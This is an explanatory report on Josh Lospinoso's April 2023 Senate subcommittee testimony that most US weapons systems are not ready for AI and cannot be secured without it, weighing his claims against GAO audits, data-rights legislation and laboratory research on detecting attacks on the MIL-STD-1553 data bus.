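# Josh Lospinoso's April 2023 Senate testimony on AI and weapons systems

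## The hearing, Lospinoso and Shift5

On 19 April 2023 Josh Lospinoso, a former Army cyber officer, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about artificial intelligence (AI) in the armed forces. He was then chief executive of Shift5, a company that collects and analyzes the data moving around inside aircraft, trains and military vehicles. His two main claims were that most of the military's major weapons systems (its aircraft, ships, vehicles and missiles, and the computers that make them work) could not supply the data that AI needs, and that the Department of Defense (DOD, which the government has also called the Department of War since 2025) could not protect them from cyberattack without AI. Under questioning he added that AI models are also open to attack, and he opposed a pause in AI development.

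### The subcommittee and its questions

The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, part of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the hearing to take testimony on "the state of artificial intelligence and machine learning applications" that could improve DOD's operations. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it ran from 9:32 to 10:48 a.m. and had three witnesses. Joe Manchin of West Virginia chaired it, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota was the ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party. Gary Peters and Eric Schmitt also asked questions. The transcript lists Jacky Rosen as present, but she does not speak in it. Manchin had also hoped to hear from Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, but the company could not attend because of a scheduling problem.

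The two senior senators had different priorities. Manchin asked how commercial developers find and correct bias in their algorithms, and how companies and the government should approach the ethics of AI. He also considered data DOD's most important resource for developing AI, and believed the Pentagon owns the data its missions produce and should be able to use it across all its systems. Rounds focused more on security. He asked which AI products already protect commercial networks, how companies guard their own data and algorithms, where the technology falls short, and how the United States could outcompete heavy foreign investment. He also asked how Congress should weigh further research against the calls for a pause.

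Nobody addressed Manchin's question about bias. The transcript's word index lists "bias" and "biases" once each, and both are in Manchin's opening statement. His question about data suited Lospinoso much better.

### The other two witnesses

Jason Matheny, president and chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that manages several federally funded research centers, spoke first. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed that DOD's cyber teams track how AI helps attackers and defenders, that the government collect more intelligence on foreign AI programs, and that DOD invest in ambitious research on AI security. His most detailed proposals, which aimed to keep advanced AI from hostile users, were export controls on chips, identity checks on cloud customers, and mandatory reports from companies that exceed set thresholds, such as having a computing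 cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, argued for speed. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*, Sankar (2023) urged DOD to invest in shared data infrastructure, to buy commercial AI instead of building its own when it could, and to give troops early versions so that developers could improve them in use. He also said at the hearing that DOD should spend at least 5 percent of its budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries", a figure that is not in his written statement.

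Lospinoso spoke last, and he was the only one of the three to build his opening around the equipment that the military already operates.

### Lospinoso's career

Lospinoso studied economics and operations research at the US Military Academy at West Point and later earned a doctorate at the University of Oxford. As an Army cyber officer, he led teams that wrote hacking tools, "dozens" of them according to a company biography reproduced in iHeart's *Josh Lospinoso, CEO & Co-Founder, Shift5* (2023). Tailored Access Operations, the National Security Agency's unit for breaking into foreign networks, used the tools, as did Army Cyber Command and the Cyber National Mission Force. Accounts of how long he served differ. Shift5's *Our Leadership Team* gives ten years as a cyber officer, and DefenseScoop's *Josh Lospinoso* gives more than a dozen years in the Army. He also wrote a programming textbook,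 *C++ Crash Course*, and co-founded RedOwl Analytics, which made software for detecting threats from an organization's own staff. Raytheon's security business, Forcepoint, bought RedOwl in 2017.

Lospinoso's concern with weapons systems predates his company, Shift5, which began in 2018. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016 required DOD to assess the cyber vulnerabilities of individual weapons systems. In his written statement to the subcommittee, *Outside perspectives to inform understanding of the state of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had spent considerable time studying such systems and that the results "unsettled us deeply".

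### What Shift5 sells

The components of an aircraft or vehicle exchange messages over an internal network called a data bus. Shift5's product captures those messages on board, and its software searches them for signs of a cyberattack or a part about to fail. The industry calls this observability, which means being able to tell what a system is doing from the data it produces. Shift5 has described the product as a subscription service for aerospace, rail, maritime and defense customers, and counts airlines, US railroads and military fleets among its users.

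In *$950 Million Contract Brings OT Cybersecurity Innovation to DoD Weapon Systems* (2022), Shift5 described itself as a cybersecurity company for "OT", or operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It later called itself an "observability platform", and by 2026 an "Operational Intelligence platform" that serves maintenance crews and operators as well as security teams. The $950 million in the 2022 headline was a ceiling on the orders for which Shift5 and other companies could compete under an Air Force contract, and Shift5 could have won any share of it or none.

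Lospinoso therefore had a commercial stake in what he told the senators. In his written statement, he asks Congress to require every major weapons system to collect and share its data, and to spend the money on "readily available technology solutions across industry" instead of on more studies. He then describes certified hardware, already on sale to the military, that can capture everything on a data bus. The description closely fits Shift5's product, though the company's name appears only in the page header. His stake does not make him wrong, and he had studied the problem before he had anything to sell, but his assurances that solutions already exist still need support from people who do not sell them.

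On 26 January 2026, Shift5 (2026) announced that Lospinoso was leaving day-to-day leadership but would remain as founder and board member, focusing on long-term vision and major product work. Toby Magsig, a former Army officer who came from the defense contractor L3Harris, replaced him as interim chief executive. Washington Technology's *Shift5 hires former L3Harris exec as interim CEO* (2026) also reported the change, and noted that Shift5's backers include the venture capital arm of Booz Allen, a large government contractor. On 23 June the board made Magsig's appointment permanent, and Shift5 (2026) reported the best first quarter in its history.

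The company appears to be growing. Its January announcement mentions a $75 million funding round and contracts for work on the F-16 fighter. Shift5 also advertises a five-year, $99 million contract to support the Army's Next Generation Command and Control program. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) explains that the program is building a shared network for the Army's weapons, sensors and software. Palantir is one of the four companies that built the program's software foundation with the Army, so two of the three witnesses from 2023 represented companies that are now involved in the program.

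### The commission he invoked

Much of the urgency in Lospinoso's testimony came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created the commission through the defense authorization act for 2019 to advise on AI and national security, and it issued its final report in 2021. Matheny had been a commissioner. Manchin praised the commission's work in his opening remarks and said Congress had enacted many of its recommendations but not all.

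In his written statement, Lospinoso endorsed the report's claims that AI will outperform humans at a wide range of tasks, with consequences for the whole world, and that AI in the hands of adversaries, especially China, will challenge America's technological lead. He then picked out three recommendations to "emphasize and sharpen": that the government manage the risks of weapons that use AI or act autonomously, that it give people good reason to trust AI systems, and that it show how a democracy can use the technology.

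As worded, the three recommendations are about control and trust, and none is obviously about getting data out of an aircraft. Lospinoso made that connection by arguing that all three depend on clean, labeled data, sound systems for storing and sharing it, and clear measures of whether an AI system works. The argument is reasonable, but he presented it as his own view, introducing it with the words "I believe".

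In his spoken testimony, he had less time and used the commission more bluntly. He told the senators that its message was that China would surpass the United States within a decade if trends continued, and he closed by saying that the commission was right. He cited it for the danger of falling behind, not as evidence that weapons systems lack usable data or that only AI can secure them.

### The two "facts" and the records of them

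Lospinoso organized his testimony around two statements that he called facts. Both appear in three versions of the testimony. The subcommittee published his six-page written statement, and the transcript has the shorter opening he delivered in the room. On its website, Shift5 posted his 2023 text of the same title, which follows the spoken opening closely but not word for word.

| | Written statement | Spoken opening, in the transcript | Version Shift5 posted |
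|---|---|---|---|
| On data and AI | "Most major weapon systems are not AI ready" | "most major weapons systems are not AI ready" | "Most major weapon systems are not AI ready" |
| On cybersecurity | "We cannot solve weapon system cybersecurity without AI" | "the DOD cannot solve weapons systems cybersecurity without artificial intelligence" | "The DoD cannot solve weapon system cybersecurity without AI" |
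| Whether weapons systems can use AI | they "cannot benefit from AI-powered technologies" | they are "incapable of hosting them" | they are "not ready for them" |
| How their components treat one another | "complete trust systems" | "blind faith architectures" | "complete-trust architectures" |
| What to collect | "full-take data capture from every bus" | "full tech data collection" | "full-take data collection" |

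"AI ready" is Lospinoso's own term. He never formally defines it, but his written statement indicates what he meant: DOD could not collect, translate, enrich, store and process the data from its weapons systems, so the systems could not benefit from AI. In his spoken opening, he adds that the systems could not run AI software either.

The word "fact" better fits his statement about whether most weapons systems were AI ready in 2023, because inspecting the equipment could in principle settle it. His statement that DOD cannot secure them without AI is a judgment about every other method, including methods that nobody has tried at scale. In support, he cited a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, and said that DOD had made little progress on the problems the report described.

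The versions differ mostly in tone, though "incapable of hosting" AI is a stronger charge than "not ready" for it. He left much of the written statement out of his spoken opening, including his demand that Congress impose data requirements on every major program and his account of how industry already captures the data.

A stenographic firm produced the transcript, and it contains mistakes. Based on the other two versions, "full tech" appears to be a mistake for "full-take", which means capturing all the traffic on a data bus instead of a selection. The transcript also misspells Shift5 as "Schift5" in one place, and it has Matheny asking for "expert controls" on AI chips where his written statement has "export controls".

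There is no prepared text to compare with the answers to questions. But MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted one of Lospinoso's answers, on the security of AI models, in nearly the same words as the transcript.

### What came up only in questioning

Lospinoso took several positions that morning only in his answers. His written statement does not mention data poisoning, which is altering the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. It also does not mention adversarial attacks, which alter the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer. He raised both when Manchin asked what Congress should learn from its failure to put guardrails on the internet early. He seems to have come prepared for the subject, since he told Manchin he expected the discussion to return to it.

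The written statement also omits the proposed pause in AI development. Rounds raised it, citing an open letter then in the news, and made his own opposition clear before asking the witnesses for their views. The written statement is milder about the defense industry, too. It mentions "contractual obligations" that prevent DOD from extracting some data. Lospinoso did not accuse the prime contractors, the companies that hold the main contracts for weapons systems, of locking up data to sell further products and services until Peters pressed him.

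### Manchin's request

After the first round of answers, Manchin asked the witnesses to put "a little team together" and send the subcommittee their thoughts on what "can be and should be done", as quickly as possible and within 30 to 60 days. He wanted to share the results with other members and begin work on legislation. He hoped to avoid another Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, which Congress has argued over ever since.

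Manchin repeated the request shortly before he left the hearing early, this time asking for recommendations on guardrails to prevent misuse of the companies' products. He never said they should be in writing, although his plan to circulate them suggests it. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported from the hearing that opinion was divided over who should develop such guardrails and how urgently. The transcript ends at the adjournment and includes no reply, and it remains unclear whether any of the three witnesses sent one.

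## Why he said most weapons systems are not ready for AI

Lospinoso's first "fact" was about data. An AI model learns from records of past events, so DOD cannot build one for an aircraft until it has captured the aircraft's data, worked out what it means and brought enough of it together. He argued that for most major weapons systems this process fails near the start, and that algorithms are of little use until DOD fixes it.

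### From the data bus to the model

Lospinoso's written statement lists maintenance among the uses of AI that weapons systems were missing. For example, a model that recognized the early signs of wear in a military aircraft's hydraulic pump would let mechanics replace the pump before it grounded the aircraft. Lospinoso did not use this example himself.

Sensors send the pump's pressure and temperature over the data bus, perhaps several times a second. Other components use each reading, for instance to update a cockpit display, and then discard it. Unless something on board records the readings, they are gone by the time the aircraft lands. A recorder that keeps only abnormal readings would capture the hours just before the pump fails but miss the earlier, gradual decline. Lospinoso therefore wanted hardware that records everything on the bus.

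Software must then translate the messages captured from the bus, because each is only a string of digits. This takes a key that shows which digits give the pressure, in what units, and for which pump. Someone also has to label the data, most importantly with the date the pump failed, because without it nobody can train a model to tell a healthy pump's readings from a failing one's. Lospinoso wrote that data scientists spend 90 percent of their time on this sort of preparation, though he gave no source for the figure.

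Pumps seldom fail, so one aircraft's records will contain few failures or none. To find a pattern, developers need to combine records from the whole fleet, which is scattered across bases. Lospinoso told the senators that DOD still had to work out how to move terabytes of data from the field to the cloud.

A data center could run the trained model on the pump's data after every flight, which is soon enough for a part that takes weeks to wear out. Warning the crew in the air would require edge computing, or processing the data on the aircraft itself. Lospinoso's complaint that weapons systems cannot host AI software therefore matters a great deal for uses in flight or in combat, but less for maintenance, where getting the data off the aircraft is enough.

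### How much of the data is lost

Peters took Lospinoso to mean that DOD collects the data but does not keep it in one place. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Lospinoso answers that the "vast majority" of the data "evaporates into the ether without ever getting collected". This is a more serious problem, because DOD can gather and clean scattered records later but cannot recover pressure readings that nobody saved.

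Lospinoso did not say how many systems were affected or how much data was lost. He spoke partly from experience, and told Manchin that when he was an officer it had driven him "absolutely crazy" that the military could take an aircraft, ground vehicle or submarine into combat without being able to collect or own its data. In his written statement, he said that in 2018 no weapons system collected anywhere near all of its data. He added that in 2022 the military for the first time finished installing the necessary equipment across an entire fleet, which he did not name, and that the services had since begun many more installations.

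The other witnesses supported part of the claim. Matheny said that the United States collects more data relevant to military operations, from more platforms, than any other country, but does not make full use of it. Sankar agreed and added that it throws away "an enormous amount". He said older software could not use the data to inform any decision, so people saw no reason to keep it. Lospinoso accepted that the country was the best in the world at collecting data, but treated weapons systems as an exception. The three accounts are compatible, since a military can store huge quantities of imagery and still lose most of the data its machines generate about themselves. None of the witnesses put a number on the loss, and two of the three represented companies that sell data software.

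### Money and contractors

Lospinoso gave Peters two reasons for the loss. In some cases, he said, "we haven't made the investment". He had just told Peters that program managers attributed the poor cybersecurity of weapons systems already in service to funding and requirements. He had also said that spending on security and on data collection would support each other. The manager of an older aircraft program has a fixed budget and a list of requirements. If recording the data bus is not on the list, the money will probably go elsewhere.

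In other cases, he said, the prime contractors "lock that data up" because they hope to build further products and services on it. They can do this because of data rights, the contract terms that decide who may access and use a system's data. That data includes both what the aircraft produces, such as the pump's pressure readings, and technical data that describes the aircraft, such as drawings, repair instructions and potentially the key to its bus messages.

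Either kind can give the manufacturer control. If the contract does not require it to hand over the key, the Air Force might be unable to read the messages it records from the pump. If the contract forbids the Air Force to share the key, a rival company with a better model cannot use the recordings. The manufacturer is then the only company that can sell predictions about the pump, so it can charge more for them.

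Lospinoso named no contractor or contract, but people outside his industry have described similar problems. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reported on a letter from the Marine Corps' second in command about the effects of these restrictions. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Army office developing an air-defense system called Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 lists proprietary data and negotiations over data rights among the difficulties it may face. Both accounts make his accusation more believable, but the Marine letter is about repair data and the Army office described only a possible problem, so they don't show how often contractors withhold the data that weapons systems generate.

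Jovovic (2026), in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate*, writes that contractors fear losing revenue and control of their intellectual property. A company that paid to develop a component has an obvious reason not to let the government pass the design to its competitors. But Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, found that intellectual property scholars disagree about this risk, and some think the changes now before Congress would protect patents and trade secrets.

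### What he asked Congress to do

Lospinoso proposed a data requirement for every major weapons system, and money to buy existing products instead of more studies, to address the lack of investment. He also wanted DOD to own the data, which would address the problem with contractors. He thought that access alone would not be enough.

Shift5 stood to gain from most of what Lospinoso proposed. A requirement to capture data on every major system would create a large market for its equipment, and a preference for existing products would favor companies that already sold them. The demand for data ownership would also help, because a prime contractor that controls access to an aircraft's data can keep a smaller company out.

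Some parts of the remedy depend more on his word than others, however. The government would benefit from owning its data whichever company recorded it, and Manchin had backed government ownership before Lospinoso spoke. The advice to buy now and skip the studies is harder to accept from a seller. Capturing everything on every system costs money, adds equipment to crowded vehicles and produces data that someone must store and move. Lospinoso told Peters that the return on investment would be very high, but gave no estimate of the cost or the savings. For some older systems, a study might show that recording only some of the data would be enough, or that the system will be retired before the equipment pays for itself.

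Sankar raised a different difficulty. He thought a rule forcing everyone to share data was "great in theory" but would not work until DOD could label the data and control who saw it and what they used it for. He argued that people with competing interests would share their data only once they trusted those controls.

### Whether the data must come first

The witnesses also differed over the order of the work, and two of them cited Project Maven, a DOD program that began in 2017, originally to have software pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Manchin had asked whether data is more important than the algorithm that learns from it. Matheny compared AI to a stool whose three legs are data, algorithms and computing power, standing on a floor of talent. He said the labor of cleaning and aligning data and getting networks to communicate had struck him most about Maven, and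 that this, rather than the algorithms, was the hard part.

Sankar used the stool analogy to make nearly the opposite point. He wanted DOD to invest in data and algorithms at the same time, because nobody builds a stool by finishing one leg first. He urged the senators to resist the idea that DOD needs "the perfect data foundation" before it does anything else. He said Maven's staff discovered that their data was "garbage" only because they had algorithms to try on it.

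Lospinoso said he completely agreed with everything he had heard, but in his written statement he said "we're only able to unleash these algorithms once we build the data foundation".

The pump example suggests that Sankar and Lospinoso were each right about a different stage. Even a poor early model might show that the sensor reports too seldom or that mechanics enter the wrong failure dates, problems that engineers might never notice by cleaning the records first. That supports Sankar on cleaning and labeling. But Maven had drone video from the start. An algorithm can't help find flaws in data that an aircraft never recorded, so capture has to come first. Sankar's remark about discarded data also supports Lospinoso, because if nobody can tell in advance which readings will be useful, there is a reason to save more of them.

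Another reason Lospinoso gave for putting data first was that algorithms do not stay secret. He told the subcommittee that researchers publish papers and theses about them, and after that "the cat is out of the bag". Keeping a model secret only delays adversaries, while data can remain unavailable to them. Matheny also thought data could give the United States an advantage, because its forces have operated around the world in a way that China's and Russia's have not.

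The argument is strongest for records of that kind, because China cannot easily reproduce decades of readings from American aircraft. It could try to steal them, a possibility Lospinoso did not address. The argument is weaker for data in general. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Schmitt that China's mass collection of data on people gave it "a significant leg up" in using AI for surveillance and control.

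### What Congress has done since

Dan Tadross of Scale AI, the company that missed the 2023 hearing, told the subcommittee in March 2025 that several annual defense authorization acts had directed or encouraged DOD to prioritize data that AI can use, but he thought Congress still had to do more. His remarks appear in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).

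The argument over contractors has since centered on a "right to repair", which would give the military the information it needs to fix its own equipment. Both chambers passed versions of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act that would have required contractors to supply the technical data for repairs, and the White House supported the idea. Fox News reported that the final act left out this requirement. Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy, the senators behind the provision, accused Congress of siding with the contractors. According to Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA*, the negotiators removed most of the repair language.

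Supporters tried again in the bills for fiscal year 2027. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12, with new repair provisions. According to the Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan (2026), these would give DOD "government-purpose rights" to technical data and software by default, unless the contractor provides evidence against it. Such rights generally let the government use the data and share it with other companies that work for it. Defense Daily found the same default in the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill. According to the committee's summary, troops could also repair their equipment under urgent conditions.

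By 15 October 2026, the full House and the Senate committee had both passed their versions of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared other parts of the two versions on that date. Robertson had reported in July that a repair provision would probably become law. There is reason for caution, because the main provision failed the previous year despite support in both chambers.

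Even if the provisions survive, they would meet only part of Lospinoso's demand. The Senate text applies to technical data and software "delivered under a contract". That might include the key to the pump's messages, which would allow the Air Force to read its recordings and let another company analyze them. The text would not require a recorder on the aircraft, and it does not clearly settle who owns the readings.

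### Later evidence on the data itself

At the March 2025 hearing, Tadross complained, much as Lospinoso had, that nearly all of the government's data goes unused. He quoted a former Secretary of the Air Force as saying, "We treat data like exhaust." When Rounds, by then the subcommittee's chairman, asked him to explain, Tadross described command exercises in which staff exchange many chat messages, after which the military erases the hard drives or leaves them in storage. He wanted to use the messages to train and test AI agents that could take over routine staff work.

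This supports a general point about wasted data but is weak evidence about weapons systems, because chat messages never pass through an aircraft's data bus. Scale AI's business also includes preparing data, so its interest in the matter resembles Shift5's. The witnesses from RAND and the AI company Cohere did not raise the subject. Tadross touched on contractor control when he said that established companies may have "troves of data" from 20 years of conflict, which makes it harder for newcomers to compete. He proposed a central store of data that any approved company could use.

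GAO, which has no commercial stake, included a rough indicator in its July 2026 assessment. GAO asked 48 weapons programs about digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system that automatically update with data from the real one. Only four programs had or planned a twin that met GAO's standards, and four more were working on versions without real-time data. One of the first four, the Navy's MQ-25 drone, already has a twin, but the manufacturers send data to it once a quarter. If the failing pump were on an MQ-25, the warning signs could reach the twin months after the pump gave out. The program plans to replace the quarterly deliveries with an automatic feed from Navy databases.

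The obstacles that programs reported to GAO also resemble those Lospinoso described. The Army's air-defense office cited the initial cost of tools, data infrastructure and skilled staff, and the time it takes to fit a model into legacy systems. Seven programs had or planned a full "digital thread", which links data about a system across its development and use. Others had trouble connecting separate computer environments or moving data between classified systems that have no automatic link.

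These figures don't measure how many weapons systems record their own data. An aircraft can save all the data on its bus without having a digital twin, and a program still designing its first aircraft has no flight data to send. In addition, GAO's assessment covers what DOD is developing and buying, while Lospinoso was mostly describing equipment already in service. The low numbers fit his claim, but they would also fit a military that records plenty of data and rarely builds digital twins.

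DOD has introduced a requirement somewhat like the one he wanted. An instruction of 21 December 2023 requires new programs to use digital engineering, which includes digital twins and threads, unless a senior official grants an exception. Programs that began earlier may use digital engineering where it is practical, beneficial and affordable, but they do not have to, so the requirement leaves out most of the older systems that concerned Lospinoso. In the 2026 act, Congress told each military department to write a standard guide to digital engineering.

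## Whether AI is needed to secure weapons systems

Lospinoso's second "fact" was that DOD cannot solve the cybersecurity of its weapons systems without AI. He never set out the argument step by step, but his written statement and spoken opening contain all its parts:

1. A weapons system contains dozens of special-purpose computers, sometimes hundreds, and they trust one another completely.
2. Attackers can reach those computers, because weapons systems have radio and satellite links and plug into maintenance laptops.
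3. Replacing the computers and their protocols with secure ones would take too long and cost too much.
4. DOD therefore has to watch the data that moves between them for signs of an attack.
5. DOD will never have enough people to review all that data.
6. So DOD needs AI to review it.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. DOD has so much data that it needs software to monitor it, but fairly simple software might be enough.

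### "Blind faith" and zero trust

Many American military aircraft, including the F-16 and F-35, use a data bus built to MIL-STD-1553, a standard DOD published in 1973. *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (Stan, Elovici and colleagues, 2017) explains how the bus works. One computer, the bus controller, sends commands to as many as 31 other components, and every component can receive every message. A command has 16 usable bits: five for the recipient's address, one for whether the recipient should send or receive, five for a location inside the recipient, and five for the amount of data. That leaves no room in the command for proof of who sent it.

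An attacker who takes over one component can therefore pose as the bus controller, or as the sensor on a hydraulic pump, and the other components will accept the false messages. Lospinoso called such designs "blind faith architectures".

He contrasted them with "zero trust", the principle that a system should trust nothing by default, inside or outside the network, and verify anything that asks for access. On a zero-trust aircraft, the cockpit display would check that a pressure reading came from the pump's sensor before showing it. Stan and colleagues, some of whom worked for an avionics company, agreed with Lospinoso that changing the components of so many existing aircraft would cost too much.

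A single weak component can give attackers access to the rest of a system. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which Lospinoso cited to the senators, describes how researchers broke into a Jeep in 2015 through a part with an internet connection. From there they reached the bus that links the car's main controls, and could shut off the engine and control the brakes.

### What DOD's testers found

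For the 2018 report, GAO reviewed reports of cybersecurity tests that DOD ran on selected weapons systems between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major programs. Its main finding was that testers routinely found flaws serious enough to threaten a mission in nearly all the systems under development.

Many of the flaws were basic. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. On several systems, nobody had changed the default passwords of commercial software, so testers looked them up online. One pair of testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another program had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws that an earlier assessment had found, and testers used the same flaws to take control. Officials there said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place because of contractor error.

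GAO withheld the names of the systems in its report for security reasons, and the nine programs were not a representative sample. Developers may also have fixed some flaws before the systems entered service, which matters because Lospinoso was mostly talking about equipment already in use.

In other ways the tests probably understated the danger. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and in at least one case they could not attack a contractor's network that the system relied on.

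Some program officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers received more access and design information than an enemy would have. Test organizations and the National Security Agency disagreed, telling GAO that real attackers do not face the same limits on time and money as testers, and that the extra help lets testers imitate more capable opponents. However, one DOD test official objected to using speed as a measure of security, since a determined attacker can spend months or years on a system. The password guessed in nine seconds is therefore better evidence of carelessness than of how much harm an enemy could do.

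The assessments that Congress ordered in section 1647 of the 2016 defense authorization act should have produced better evidence about equipment in service. DOD had to finish them by the end of 2019 and plan how to reduce the risks. When GAO reported in 2018, DOD was combining existing results with some new tests, mostly on systems already in service. Some of those systems had been fielded without a cybersecurity test. Lospinoso wrote that cell phones "seem like impregnable fortresses" next to the weapons systems he had studied, but he gave no findings that an outsider could check.

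### Why operators missed the attacks

The 2018 report also provides the best public evidence on whether people can monitor these systems unaided. According to GAO, one test team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another team was deliberately "noisy" and still went undetected. System logs often recorded what the testers did, but operators did not read them, and one system had no procedure for reviewing its logs. When a team forced a system to reboot, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

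The unread logs support Lospinoso's view that DOD needs software to read them. Some of the systems already had such software, though. In several tests it correctly identified the intruders, but the operators never learned of it. On one system the warning was always "red", so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. A better detector would not have helped much in those cases unless it also raised fewer false alarms and got its warnings to someone who could act on them.

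### How false alarms add up

Lospinoso called intrusion prevention a "classification problem". The software classifies each message on the data bus as normal or malicious, and it can miss an attack or raise a false alarm over a normal message. One method is anomaly detection, which flags traffic that differs from the normal pattern. This suits a military data bus because the designers fix the order and timing of most messages in advance.

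Even an accurate detector can raise too many false alarms, because it checks a huge number of messages and very few are attacks. Suppose a bus carries 1,000 messages a second, and a detector catches every attack and wrongly flags only one normal message in a million. A four-hour flight produces 14.4 million messages and about 14 false alarms. If an enemy attacks one flight in 10,000, the detector raises about 144,000 false alarms for every attack. Crews would soon ignore it, much as the operators ignored the warning that was always red.

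The attack rate in this example is invented, and the ratio of false alarms to attacks depends heavily on it. In a war where the enemy attacked one flight in ten, the same detector would raise 144 false alarms per attack.

Grouping messages helps even more. Many attacks involve a burst of malicious messages, so the software could wait until it has flagged two or three in the same second. If false flags occur independently of one another, the numbers fall very quickly:

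| When the software raises an alarm | False alarms per flight | False alarms per attack |
|---|---|---|
| After any flagged message | 14.4 | 144,000 |
| After two or more in the same second | 0.007 | 72 |
| After three or more in the same second | 0.000002 | 0.02 |

However, the stricter rules would miss an attacker who needs only one malicious message. False flags are also unlikely to be independent in practice, because a loose connector or a failing sensor could produce hundreds of odd messages in one second. If that happened on one flight in 100, it would cause 100 false alarms per attack under any of the three rules.

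The software could rule out many of these false alarms by comparing each burst with maintenance records, readings from other sensors and what the aircraft was doing at the time. If this explained 95 of the 100 bursts, five false alarms would remain for each real attack, few enough for specialists to investigate every one. Lospinoso wanted models that similarly distinguish maintenance problems from cyberattacks. AI probably has the most to add here, because a fixed rule is enough to count flags, but it is much harder to write one that weighs several kinds of evidence.

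### Two experiments on the military bus

Stan and colleagues tested a detector on real MIL-STD-1553 hardware in a laboratory. It learned from about four seconds of normal traffic, counting how often each kind of message followed every other kind and measuring the time before a message repeated. It then flagged any pair of consecutive messages that was less likely than the least likely pair in the training data.

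The team staged three attacks. In two, an impostor sent false data, and in the third it flooded the bus with fake commands. The detector caught all 3,432 malicious messages and raised no false alarms over 18,919 normal ones. On two logs from a real system, false alarms fell to zero or nearly zero after a few seconds of training. Those logs covered about two and a half minutes in total and contained no attacks.

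This result is promising, but the test was far too short to show that the detector would be usable in flight. When a detector makes no mistakes in a test, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the highest error rate that fits the result, at 95 percent confidence. Here the limit is about 159 false alarms per million messages, or roughly 2,300 on the four-hour flight. To support a rate of one per million, the team would have needed about three million normal messages without a false alarm, which is 50 minutes of traffic at 1,000 messages a second.

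Another limitation, which Stan and colleagues acknowledged, is that the detector checks the order and timing of messages but not the data inside them. If an attacker sent a false pressure reading when the real one was due, the detector would probably miss it.

*AnoMili* (Levy, Maman and colleagues, 2022) combines several defenses, which the team tested against 10 attack scenarios on two laboratory setups. When the aircraft starts, one neural network checks the voltage on the bus for signs of an extra device, even one that sends no messages. Other models use voltage to identify which component sent each message. Another looks for messages that do not fit their context, and it caught every abnormal message without a false alarm, both on the team's own data and on data from an earlier study. The system also explains its alerts to the pilot in plain terms, such as which device an attacker has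 taken over.

The models that identified the sender were more than 99.45 percent accurate. At exactly 99.45 percent, a system that judged each message separately would misidentify the sender about 79,000 times on the four-hour flight. Results from a small laboratory setup may also not hold on an aircraft. Levy and colleagues found that an earlier voltage method, which had worked well with three devices on the bus, became less accurate with four or more. The real systems in the 2017 study had 17 and 20 components.

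Lospinoso wrote that several algorithms are "very good at detecting many kinds of cyberattacks against weapon systems". The two experiments support this for some attacks in a laboratory. Neither experiment tested a detector against attacks on an aircraft in flight, or with nearly as many messages as a fleet produces.

### Whether DOD "cannot" do it without AI

Many of the flaws in the 2018 report have ordinary remedies. DOD does not need AI to change a default password, encrypt the traffic inside a system or fix the remaining 19 flaws on a list of 20. Lospinoso also recommended some ordinary measures, including access controls, patch management and incident planning, and wrote that each practice reinforces the others. His claim is easier to defend if he meant that DOD needs AI as well as these measures.

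Some defenses of the data bus itself also work without AI. Levy and colleagues designed a hardware check that blocks an outgoing message if the sender's address in it differs from the real address of the device sending it. The check stopped every impersonation attempt in their scenarios. DOD would have to modify the hardware that connects each component to the bus, so the cost problem Lospinoso raised still applies, but it would not have to change the software on those components.

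The claim also depends on what counts as AI. The 2017 detector is little more than a table of how often one message follows another. Its inventors call it machine learning, and by that standard much of the software that could monitor a data bus is AI. But Lospinoso opened his testimony with ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and these experiments don't suggest that DOD needs anything that advanced to detect a message that arrives at the wrong time.

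Lospinoso's case is strongest for an old aircraft whose components accept one another's messages without verifying them and that DOD cannot afford to rebuild. Levy and colleagues argue that firewalls and other common protections do not suit the MIL-STD-1553 bus, partly because they need too much computing power and partly because many of the older systems attached to it cannot be changed. No person can read 1,000 messages a second, so software has to monitor them, and software that learns from the traffic can be useful when nobody has told DOD how to interpret the messages.

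After detecting an attack, operators still have to stop it and restore the system. In some tests they failed to stop an attack they knew about, and in one case they needed outside help to restore the system. GAO also pointed out that shutting down and rebooting, a common response in an office, is a problem on an aircraft. Letting the software block suspicious messages automatically would be faster, but a false alarm could then block a command the pilot needs.

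### Contracts and testing since 2018

GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), was more positive about DOD's progress than Lospinoso was. It found that programs had better access to experts and were doing or planning more cybersecurity tests, and that DOD had issued more guidance. It was too early to tell whether any of this would make the weapons more secure. Progress was also uneven. In 2020, 14 of 42 major programs had not completed any cybersecurity assessment.

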